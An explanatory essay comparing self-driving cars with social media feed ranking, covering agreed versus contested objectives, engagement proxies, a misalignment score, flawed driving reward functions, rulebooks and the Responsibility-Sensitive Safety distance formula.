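# Agreed and contested objectives in AI: self-driving cars compared with social media ranking

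## What does it mean for technical, product and social problems to line up?

In a self-driving car, software does all of the driving. A social media feed is the stream of posts that people scroll through on services such as Facebook, Instagram and X. Software chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, which engineers call feed ranking. Both systems depend on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on large amounts of recorded behaviour until its outputs become useful, rather than writing out every decision by hand.

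Both are also widely used. Waymo has reported lessons from more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), and Meta says it ranks the Facebook feeds of more than 2 billion people (*Ranking and content*). Better driving software seems to make roads safer, whereas better ranking software has not ended the complaints about social media. This may be because nearly everyone wants a car to arrive without hurting anyone, while people want different and sometimes incompatible things from a feed. Testing that explanation requires a rough idea of how each system works and a few definitions.

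### From sensor data to a planned path

A self-driving car has to perceive its surroundings, predict what other road users will do, and plan a way through them, as Waymo (2024) describes for its own vehicles. Cameras read street signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar tracks how fast things are moving, even in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo also gives the car a detailed map as another input, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

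Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the car's model uses sensor readings to plan its movements. One part of the model combines the readings over time to describe the objects in the scene. A slower part, trained on both images and language, handles rare situations. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, for example, this part can signal that the car should take another route or turn round, even though the lanes beside the vehicle may be physically clear. A third part uses both results to predict the movements of other road users and generate a trajectory, the car's planned path. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a safeguard if the path risks a collision.

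Much of the training uses reinforcement learning in simulation, in which the model receives a numerical reward or penalty for its actions and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. Another model, the Critic, checks driving in simulation and on the road for dangerous or illegal manoeuvres, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking.

### From candidate posts to an ordered list

Most people have more posts waiting than they could read in one session. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, sets out four steps for ranking posts from the friends, pages and groups a user follows. First, the system gathers everything these sources have shared, except posts flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model then cuts the collection to about 500. Next, larger models predict how the user will respond to each post, for example whether they will scroll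 past it, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the other site. Finally, the system uses these predictions to give each post a relevance score and sorts the posts by score, with some adjustment so that one type of post does not fill the screen.

These predictions draw on a detailed record of users' habits. Meta's list of inputs includes how often someone has watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past two weeks, and how often they have scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past seven days.

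The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a similar process. According to X, the "For You" feed draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and filters out duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A model then estimates the probability of 15 different actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. Each post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and the feed shows the posts with the highest scores.

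### Objectives and the numbers that stand in for them

An objective is what people want a system to achieve, stated in their own words, such as "get me to the airport safely" or "show me what matters to me". A computer cannot work towards a sentence like that directly. It needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour with a number, which the learning system tries to make as large as possible. A car's reward function might, to use invented figures, subtract 1,000 points for a collision, 5 for a hard stop and 1 for each minute of delay. Any such formula fixes trade-offs that the sentence left open. A car trained on this one would make as many as 200 hard stops, or arrive nearly 17 hours late, to avoid one collision.

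Specification means turning an objective into a formula, rules or training examples that a machine can follow. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the path from a person's wishes to a machine's behaviour into three stages, any of which can go wrong: working out the goal, conveying it to the machine, and getting the machine to translate it into the right actions. Even an objective that seems obvious and that everyone shares can be hard to convey. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, for *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver, so the company's model learns from data how to represent the objects around it. Anca Dragan, who has worked on robot arms, self-driving cars at Waymo and Google's Gemini model, treats the choice of what to optimise as a deeper and harder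 question than how to optimise it for all three in the lecture *What to optimize for* (2025).

Engineers often cannot measure what people care about at the moment of decision, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Most recommender systems, which include feed ranking systems, optimise quantities that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks, time spent or the number of daily users, according to *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022). A system can improve a proxy without serving the objective. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, give clickbait as an early case, in which systems that maximised clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content's quality. Designers responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page, and later by training models on examples that human reviewers had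 labelled as clickbait.

The usual proxy for feeds is engagement, which is users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement is evidence of revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. The two can differ, as when someone spends an hour every evening reading political quarrels but says in a survey that they would rather see news from friends. Facebook's ranking draws on both, since Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining predictions about behaviour with predictions from user surveys. Weighting them means choosing how far to trust people's behaviour over what they say, and relying on engagement alone is not a neutral choice. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that engagement may favour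 particular, individualistic values even when nobody has chosen them.

### One improvement, followed upwards

An AI system's technical, product and social problems line up when progress on the technical problem brings progress on the other two. The technical problem is to make the system score well on its metric. The product problem is to make it serve its users and its owner. The social problem is to make its effects acceptable to everyone affected, including people who never chose to use it. Stray and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask that recommendations fit the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit separate "direct" alignment with a system's operator from "social" alignment with everyone it affects.

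Suppose engineers improve a car's predictions so that it begins to brake for a pedestrian half a second sooner. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 6.7 metres in that time. At the technical level, simulated collisions fall and the Critic flags fewer hard stops. The product also improves, because the passenger gets a smoother ride and the company is responsible for fewer injuries. The pedestrian, who has no contract with the company and may dislike its cars, is safer too, and the driver behind has more warning. Earlier prediction lets the car stop more gently for the same pedestrian without having to stop more often. People who disagree about how cautious cars should be, given that needless braking holds up traffic, can therefore all welcome it.

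Suppose a feed's engineers get better at predicting who will reply to a post. The old model estimated that a certain user had a 5 per cent chance of replying to each of two posts. The new one correctly estimates 2 per cent for the first and 8 per cent for the second, so the second moves up the feed. This is a clear success by the technical measure.

At the product level the result is less certain. More replies may keep people on the service, which suits an owner who sells advertising, and a user may be glad to find a friend's question near the top. But people also reply when they are angry. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that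 matched them, and the researchers link this to users' greater tendency to engage with content they disagree with. X may not want every reply, either. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the company's public code from December 2026, reports labels for posts that fish for replies. Labeled posts would get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule is switched on.

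These findings suggest that the proxy is faulty, which engineers can work on, but replacing it shows why the third level is harder. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political posts selected for them by the engagement-based ranking on X, then called Twitter. A ranking based on users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content and hostility towards political opponents, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. People who worry most about hostility will call that progress, while those who worry most about political isolation may not, even if they all accept the study's results. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, trace many such difficulties to conflicts between values. Free expression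 can conflict with safety, for example, because letting users say whatever they like can leave others feeling threatened. Predicting replies more accurately does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

### The thesis as three claims

An objective is agreed when the people affected rank most concrete outcomes in the same order, and contested when informed people affected rank them differently. In its strongest form, the thesis is that with an agreed objective:

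1. nearly everyone recognises a failure as a failure;
2. better optimisation benefits nearly everyone;
3. technical work therefore turns into social benefit.

With a contested objective, all three fail.

Suppose a system can produce one of two outcomes, A or B. If everyone prefers B, a system that delivers B more reliably leaves nobody worse off by their own standards, and its engineers benefit society just by doing their job well. But if half the people affected prefer A, the same improvement helps one half and hurts the other, and making the system even better at delivering B makes that loss more certain. The people who lose will describe the system as broken, while its engineers will point to a rising metric, and more engineering cannot settle the disagreement.

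The claims concern particular outcomes and groups of people, and do not divide technologies neatly into two kinds. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) models misalignment as varying with the population and the domain, and applies the model to cases from social media moderation to the behaviour of autonomous vehicles. Clickbait is a social media problem, but Stray and colleagues count it among the "relatively simple and uncontroversial concepts", and engineers made progress against it in the way the thesis predicts for cars. In the same paper, Stray and colleagues call the precise definition of hateful posts and misinformation politically contested.

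Ease of measurement, rather than agreement on objectives, could explain the contrast between cars and feeds. A collision is a visible event with a time and a place, whereas a feed's influence on someone's mood or politics builds up slowly among many other influences. Engineers may be making progress on self-driving cars because they can count the failures.

The other is incentives. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who builds a recommender to maximise engagement, learns that it has sharply increased political polarization, and changes nothing. This puts the company in conflict with the public, even though nearly everyone outside the company might agree that the result is bad. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, notes that for feeds, as for cars, the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable. If incentives were the whole explanation,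 a feed whose owner had no commercial reason to chase engagement would satisfy nearly everyone. Users of such a feed would still argue about what it should show them if the thesis is right.

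## How can one tell whether an objective is agreed?

Whether people agree on an objective is separate from whether it is clear and whether experts know how to reach it, though people often call an objective agreed when they mean one of the other two. A project can fail for lack of any of the three. If engineers cannot make a feed "informative", the reason may be that users want different things from it, that nobody can measure informativeness, or that nobody knows how to increase it. The thesis about cars and feeds concerns only the disagreement among users.

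### Agreement, measurement and know-how

Agreement, measurement and know-how can combine in eight ways:

| Objective | Do people agree on it? | Can anyone measure it? | Does anyone know how to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a standard part from the cheapest vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning a city of an earthquake a day ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comforting a frightened child | Yes | No | Yes |
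| Curing chronic pain that has no visible cause | Yes | No | No |
| Closing shops on Sundays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raising a country's birth rate | No | Yes | No |
| Building new houses in a traditional style | No | No | Yes |
| Making a country more patriotic | No | No | No |

The answers are rough. Doctors can ask patients to rate their pain, for example, but they have no instrument to check the rating against.

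Writers on organisations sometimes fail to distinguish between agreeing on a goal and defining it clearly. *Coping with Uncertainty* lists a 1976 definition of ambiguity, by March and Olsen, that covers both inconsistent and ill-defined goals. A management blog's summary of decision theory, *contingency decision making framework* (2013), assumes that standards of performance are clear once managers agree on goals. But managers who all want healthier workers may not know how to measure their success. In discussing how companies should divide decisions between people and AI, *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) gives workers' health as an example of an abstract goal and finding the cheapest vendor as an example of a measurable one. It argues that AI systems struggle to act when nobody has defined a measurable goal.

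An older scheme separates agreement about outcomes from agreement about causes. The sociologist James D. Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden published it as a grid in *Comparative studies in administration* (1959). They asked whether the people making a decision prefer the same outcomes, and whether they hold the same beliefs about what each option would cause. Each combination calls for a different way of deciding:

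| | Same preferences about outcomes | Different preferences about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same beliefs about causes** | Computation | Compromise |
| **Different beliefs about causes** | Judgement | Inspiration |

A delivery firm that wants the shortest route can compute it. Doctors who all want a patient to live but disagree about the diagnosis have to pool their judgement. Two departments that both know what a budget cut would do to them, but want different outcomes, have to bargain. A group that shares neither preferences nor beliefs may break up, and may need a leader or a new idea to unite it.

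The grid helps anyone running a feed distinguish disagreements that an experiment could settle from those that need negotiation. But people can agree about causes and still be wrong, as doctors were about bloodletting. The grid also leaves out measurement, perhaps because human staff, unlike a learning system, can act on an instruction such as "keep the patient comfortable" without a formula or training examples.

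In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly divides AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is working out how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, which covers both specification and know-how. The normative part is deciding which values to encode. Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers could finish the technical part first and load in whatever values people chose later.

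Gabriel doubts that the choice of method is fully independent of the choice of values. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, so it fits well with utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce. It fits less well with a theory of rights, which holds that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The choice of method may therefore limit which values engineers can encode.

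Learning values from data does not avoid the normative question either. Some methods infer a reward function from people's behaviour, but someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include. Gabriel also points out that people can be mistaken, so what they do or believe cannot establish what a system ought to do. Calling an objective "agreed" likewise only describes the views of the people affected, who could all be wrong.

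### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts two imaginary meetings. In the first, people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching and must decide whether to go down to the basement. In the second, the same people must decide whether their community should permit abortion. Pielke calls the first "tornado politics" and the second "abortion politics".

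Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) adapts the first case so that the basement is fairly safe, while a shelter some distance away is completely safe for anyone who reaches it in time. Everyone wants the best chance of survival, so a good forecast of the tornado's path nearly settles which to choose. Facts about abortion, by contrast, are likely to be used by people who have already chosen a side to argue for it. According to the essay, science can help to resolve uncertainty but not a conflict of values.

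Most disputes are partly about facts and partly about values. One can tell the two parts apart by asking what each side would choose if both accepted the same forecast. Suppose a council proposes to cut the speed limit on a main road from 30 to 20 miles an hour. One resident expects fewer injuries and another expects no change. A trial could show who is right, so this part of the dispute is tornado politics. Now suppose the trial finds that the lower limit prevents one serious injury a year and adds a minute to 5,000 journeys a day. If both residents accept these figures and still disagree, they disagree about values, and a longer trial will not settle the dispute.

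People do not always reveal whether they disagree about facts or about values. *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, describes advocates who present their case as science to move attention from disputed values to widely shared ones. For example, a resident who dislikes the look of wind turbines may argue that they kill birds, since almost everyone wants to protect birds. The two sides then appear to share an objective and disagree only about facts. If the resident is just as opposed after seeing strong evidence that the turbines are harmless to birds, the dispute was about something else. Pielke (2011) wants people to discuss such values openly instead of using science as a "proxy battlefield".

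In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review for American Scientist, Jasanoff (2008) objects that the line between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as knowledge grows. One of her examples is climate change, where new findings have made people less willing to tolerate behaviour they once treated as a matter of lifestyle. Pannell Discussions classes the same issue as abortion politics and criticises scientists who treat it like a tornado. Both descriptions are partly right, because "climate change" covers many questions. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much people today should give up for people in 2100.

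Jasanoff also suggests that technology can change whether an objective is contested. She was writing when researchers had begun to reprogram ordinary cells to behave like stem cells, which promised to make the use of human embryos unnecessary. Neither side of the embryo debate would have had to change its values, because no one would have had to choose between research and protecting embryos. Engineers can therefore sometimes make progress on a contested objective by finding an option that both sides prefer to the old ones.

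### Ranking concrete outcomes

One way to test whether an objective is agreed is to describe particular outcomes, including their drawbacks, and ask the people affected which they prefer. This is a better test than asking whether they endorse a general goal. Nearly everyone would sign a statement that cars should be safe and feeds should be informative, because signing doesn't require them to give anything up and lets each person decide what the words mean.

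Almost everyone will rank a self-driving car arriving ten minutes late above one hitting a cyclist. They will agree less about how to rank a 20-minute trip with one injury crash in every million trips against a 25-minute trip with one in every two million. Some people will think the extra safety is worth five minutes and others will not, although all of them want cars to be safe.

Suppose a feed has room near the top for one of two accurate and informative posts. One reports a violent crime on the user's street last night, and the other shows that crime across the city has fallen for five years. Some people would choose the first because it may help the user stay safe. Others would choose the second because they think a feed full of individual crimes gives people a false picture of their city. Part of this disagreement is factual, since an experiment could test how each post affects people's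 beliefs. But people who agree that a feed should be informative can still disagree about how much a useful warning is worth if it also makes people more fearful.

The test can also uncover agreement where people expect none. Geoffrey Miller argues in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) that people's values differ more than they tend to realise. In the discussion below the essay, however, Miller accepts that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. They can agree on this ranking while holding very different religious or philosophical views about why murder is wrong. "Human health" is a less settled objective than it sounds. Miller doubts that everyone would welcome even an AI that invented regenerative medicine, since many people regard mortality as natural and good.

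People can accept a decision without ranking the options the same way. In 1984 Britain's Warnock report on embryo research drew a line at 14 days, allowing regulated experiments on embryos before that age and none afterwards. Jasanoff credits the rule with creating a politically acceptable boundary. Someone who thinks all such research is wrong would still rank a complete ban above the 14-day rule, so the objective remained contested even though the decision held.

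The result of the test depends on which outcomes the researchers choose. A list made up mostly of pairs like lateness and an injured cyclist will make any objective look agreed. The most useful pairs are choices that designers actually face, which often involve small differences in risk, time or tone. The people who answer should include everyone affected, and they should have the same information about the likely consequences, so that a factual dispute is not mistaken for a dispute about values. Even then, individual rankings may not add up to a consistent group ranking, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

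### Putting a number on disagreement

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans and colleagues propose a misalignment score based on the probability that two agents picked at random from a population hold incompatible goals. The agents can be people or AI systems.

In the simplest case, each agent has one goal and every goal rules out the others. If half of a large town wants a park on a disused site and half wants a car park, two randomly chosen residents will conflict half the time, so the score is 0.5. If 90 per cent want the park, the chance of picking one person from each side, and so the score, drops to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

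The full version allows for partial conflict and for differences in how much people care. Each pair of goals receives a conflict value between 0, for fully compatible, and 1, for fully incompatible. Each agent also has a weight for each "problem area", a group of related issues, which represents how important that area is to the agent. The contribution of a pair of agents is:

conflict × √(first agent's weight × second agent's weight)

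The score for one problem area is the average over all pairs, and the overall score is the average over all areas. Because the formula multiplies the two weights, an agent who does not care about an area at all adds no misalignment there.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to a large retailer whose app recommends products. The agents are a customer, the retailer and the recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, the app saves time by suggesting familiar items. Late at night, it leads the same customer to buy holiday goods on clearance, which ends in guilt, wasted money and refunds. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price and the retailer wants profit. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to move its stock. The recommender's objective in both areas is to maximise the value of the order.

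The paper's conflict values and weights give these results:

| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
| Sum of the three pairs | 0.269 | 1.272 |
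| Sum with each pair in both orders | 0.538 | 2.544 |
| Divided by 6 ordered pairs | **0.09** | **0.42** |

The overall score is 0.26, the average of the scores for the two areas. More than half of the household score comes from the conflict between the customer and the recommender. The same system, with the same goal of maximising the order, can therefore suit a customer in one setting and work against that customer in another.

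The driving example comes from CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving software. A pedestrian appears unexpectedly and the vehicle has to make an emergency manoeuvre. The vehicle and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding problems in eight areas, including hitting pedestrians, hitting other vehicles, running red lights and failing to keep to an appropriate speed. But Kierans and colleagues assume that the two may conflict over how to avoid these problems, and they simulate different levels of conflict in a population of 1,000 vehicles and pedestrians.

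The score stays low at almost every mix of vehicles and pedestrians, even when the conflict value is at its maximum of 1, because most of the eight areas have low weights. Pedestrian collisions have a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian, but appropriate speed has only 0.30 and 0.01. With 500 vehicles, 500 pedestrians and a conflict value of 1, the formula gives about 0.11, compared with 0.50 if every weight were 1. Averaging over the eight areas hides the higher score for pedestrian collisions, which is about 0.35.

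The calculation assumes complete conflict and still produces this low score, so the score is not evidence that people agree about driving.

### How much the score depends on its inputs

The paper's shopping example uses one agent of each kind, but the paper notes that it is easy to add others. With 100 customers who all want to avoid impulse buying, one retailer and one recommender, the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.02, even though each customer has exactly the same conflict with the recommender as before. The score falls because nearly all the random pairs now consist of two customers, who agree with each other. On a service with billions of users, a conflict between the company and every user would barely raise the score.

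Removing an agent also changes the score. The recommender is arguably the retailer's tool, with no interests of its own, and without it the household score is 0.32. The model also has no term for differences in power, and all agents are equally likely to be picked, even though the retailer, unlike the customer, can redesign the app.

Kierans and colleagues chose the weights in the shopping case themselves. In the driving case, they took the vehicle's weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. If the customer's weight for household goods were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the household score would be 0.28, and at 1.0 it would be 0.52. The overall score also depends on how the problem areas are divided. Splitting groceries into fresh food, frozen food and drinks, each with the original grocery score, would lower the overall score from 0.26 to 0.17 without changing anything for the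 customer. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that problem areas are hard to define rigorously.

Identifying the customer's goal also takes judgement. The paper records it as avoiding impulse buying, which is probably what the customer would say the next morning. A retailer that relied on revealed preferences would instead record the goal as buying decorations, as the customer was doing at midnight, and would find much less conflict. Kierans and colleagues allow each agent only one goal in each area. Their suggestion for someone who wants both to eat a cookie and to cut down on sugar is to split the area in two and combine the results according to the person's weights, but they leave testing this to future work.

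To tell whether an objective is agreed, it makes sense to count only the people affected. In the shopping example with 100 customers, the customers all want the same thing, so counting them alone correctly gives a household score of 0. Their conflict with the retailer is a problem of incentives.

The conflict values should come from those people as well. Researchers could ask a representative sample to choose between pairs of concrete outcomes, then calculate how often two randomly chosen people disagree about each pair. They should report the score for each pair separately, because an average can hide large differences. For example, a survey about cars might find a score of 0.02 for hitting a cyclist versus arriving late and 0.48 for a slightly safer trip versus a slightly faster one, which average to 0.25.

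## Why is an agreed goal still hard to write down for a car?

Nearly everyone would rather a car arrived late than hit a cyclist. To act on that preference, a learning system needs to know how much worse the collision is, and how to weigh everything else that matters on a drive. When people say what they want from a car, they tend to leave most of this out. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Wolchover, 2020) quotes Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies human-robot interaction. Sadigh expects anyone on the street would ask a self-driving car for "collision avoidance", although people have many other preferences. Extremely cautious cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

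### Scoring a crash above a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely, and for nine of these they could estimate the total reward for a whole drive. They then compared two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.)

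It is easy to accidentally write a formula that scores a crash above staying stopped. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each per cent of the route it completes and loses 30 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20, while one that stays parked scores 0. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives another example. If a formula subtracts points for every second of delay, a car facing an obstacle that never moves will eventually lose more points by waiting than by driving into it.

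A formula can put the two cases in the right order and still tolerate far too many crashes. To check for this, Knox and colleagues add a third case, a successful trip, and ask how often a car would have to succeed for driving to score the same as staying parked. If G is the total score for a drive and p is the chance of success, the break-even point is where:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

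Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores −400. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving breaks even with staying parked when 100p − 400(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 0.8, or four successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 km per crash. A car that crashes every 46 km on average would therefore score higher than one that stays parked.

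The same equation gives the penalty needed for any chosen level of safety. Suppose people would tolerate only one crash per 500,000 km. The car would then have to complete 49,999.5 trips for each crash, earning 4,999,950 points at 100 points a trip. The crash penalty therefore has to be about 5 million points, or 12,500 times the original penalty.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine break-even points with estimates of how often American drivers crash. Their lowest standard was the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds driving over the legal alcohol limit. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed a crash rate 2,000 times as high.

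Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained model crashes constantly, and if it loses millions of points each time, it may learn not to move. But a penalty low enough for early training is too small for a finished car. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a model that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value.

The review covers research systems that are at least five years old, so it can't be used to judge the software in today's robotaxis. But it shows that experts who all wanted cars to avoid crashing could still write formulas that rewarded crashing.

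### Misleading hints and missing outcomes

A model that earns a reward only when it reaches its destination gets little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Engineers often add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Some designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and others penalised changing lanes.

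These hints can work against the objective. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the track and reported that the cars stayed there even when another line would have been better.

A safer way to give hints is to assign a value to each position on the route, such as the percentage completed, and at each step award the difference between the new value and the old one. A car gains 10 points by driving from 20 to 30 per cent and loses 10 by going back, so it gains nothing by driving in circles. The designer also has to take back the accumulated points when the trip ends, or a car that crashes halfway keeps 50 points. With both precautions, the hints speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall. Knox and colleagues looked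 closely at eight papers that used shaping, and none of them separated the hints from the real objective or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

Designers can also leave out something that matters. Outcomes that the reward function does not measure have no effect on the reward, so a car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may accelerate and brake violently. A full list of what matters would include fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law, pollution and the effects on people outside the car.

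Even an outcome that designers remember to include can be hard to measure. They could measure progress as the share of the route completed. But if one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest, both average 50 per cent. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

Several of these problems persisted. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed simply added the parts of the reward together, and that nine left out comfort entirely. Many gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped something slowly or hit a pedestrian at speed. None adjusted the reward function to the driving context. More recently, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a reward with two parts, one for following traffic rules and one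 that penalises departures from what an expert driver did. It has no separate terms for finishing the trip, smoothness or comfort, though copying the expert may produce some of these.

### Ranking rules instead of adding points

When a formula adds points together, enough small gains can outweigh a serious loss. A rulebook avoids this by ranking rules by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives every possible path a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. In the simplest version, the software compares paths on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

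One of their examples has an obstacle blocking part of the lane ahead. The car has four options:

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Short |
| Cross the lane line | No | Yes | No | Longer |
| Cross the line by a wide margin | No | Yes | No | Longest |

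The top rule is not to get blocked, so the car can't stop. If the second rule is to stay in the lane, the car squeezes past the obstacle. If the second rule is to keep clear of the obstacle, the two paths that cross the line are equally good, and the car takes the shorter one.

The scores need to measure how badly a path breaks a rule, because a car sometimes has to break one. For a speed limit, the score can be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For a rule against hitting people, the score can be the energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible.

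Ranking safety above progress means nobody has to decide whether a crash should count for 5 million points, but choosing thresholds for the safety rules brings back some of the same difficulty. Every drive carries some risk, so a car that put avoiding the slightest chance of a collision above all progress would never set off. Somebody has to choose a distance or level of risk that the safety rules treat as good enough, so that ordinary paths tie at 0 and the car can choose between them based on progress.

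Somebody also has to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in nuTonomy's cars and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They regarded only the top priority, human safety, as settled. They thought the public should discuss the other important priorities rather than leave engineers to decide them alone.

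Researchers have since brought rankings of objectives into reinforcement learning. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) converts a ranking into weights, but lets a collision override every other part of the reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps the objectives in order instead of adding them up: safety first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 driving rules into groups, ranked the groups, and compared the ranking with people's choices between pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios. The ranking matched people's overall preference about 81 per cent of the time. That is close to the best one could expect, since a typical individual agreed with the overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time.

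Many of the remaining errors depended on context. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to each scenario, the match rose to about 86 per cent. The exact wording of a rule also mattered, since checking whether the centre of the car was on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car, changed the result for 69 pairs. Their data did not allow them to test progress or comfort, so the experiment cannot show whether the ranking balances safety and progress correctly.

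### Calculating a safe distance

A rule such as "keep a safe distance" still needs a definition of "safe". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that test drives alone could not prove a car safe enough. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

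The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see well, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the model imagines a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes fairly gently. The smallest safe gap is:

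d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. During the response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is 0.

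Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

The proof that this works goes one dangerous moment at a time. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car has to respond in the way the formula assumes. Since d is long enough for that response, the rear car cannot hit the front car before stopping or regaining a safe gap. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment in the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used software that checks mathematical proofs to confirm the result for cars following one another.

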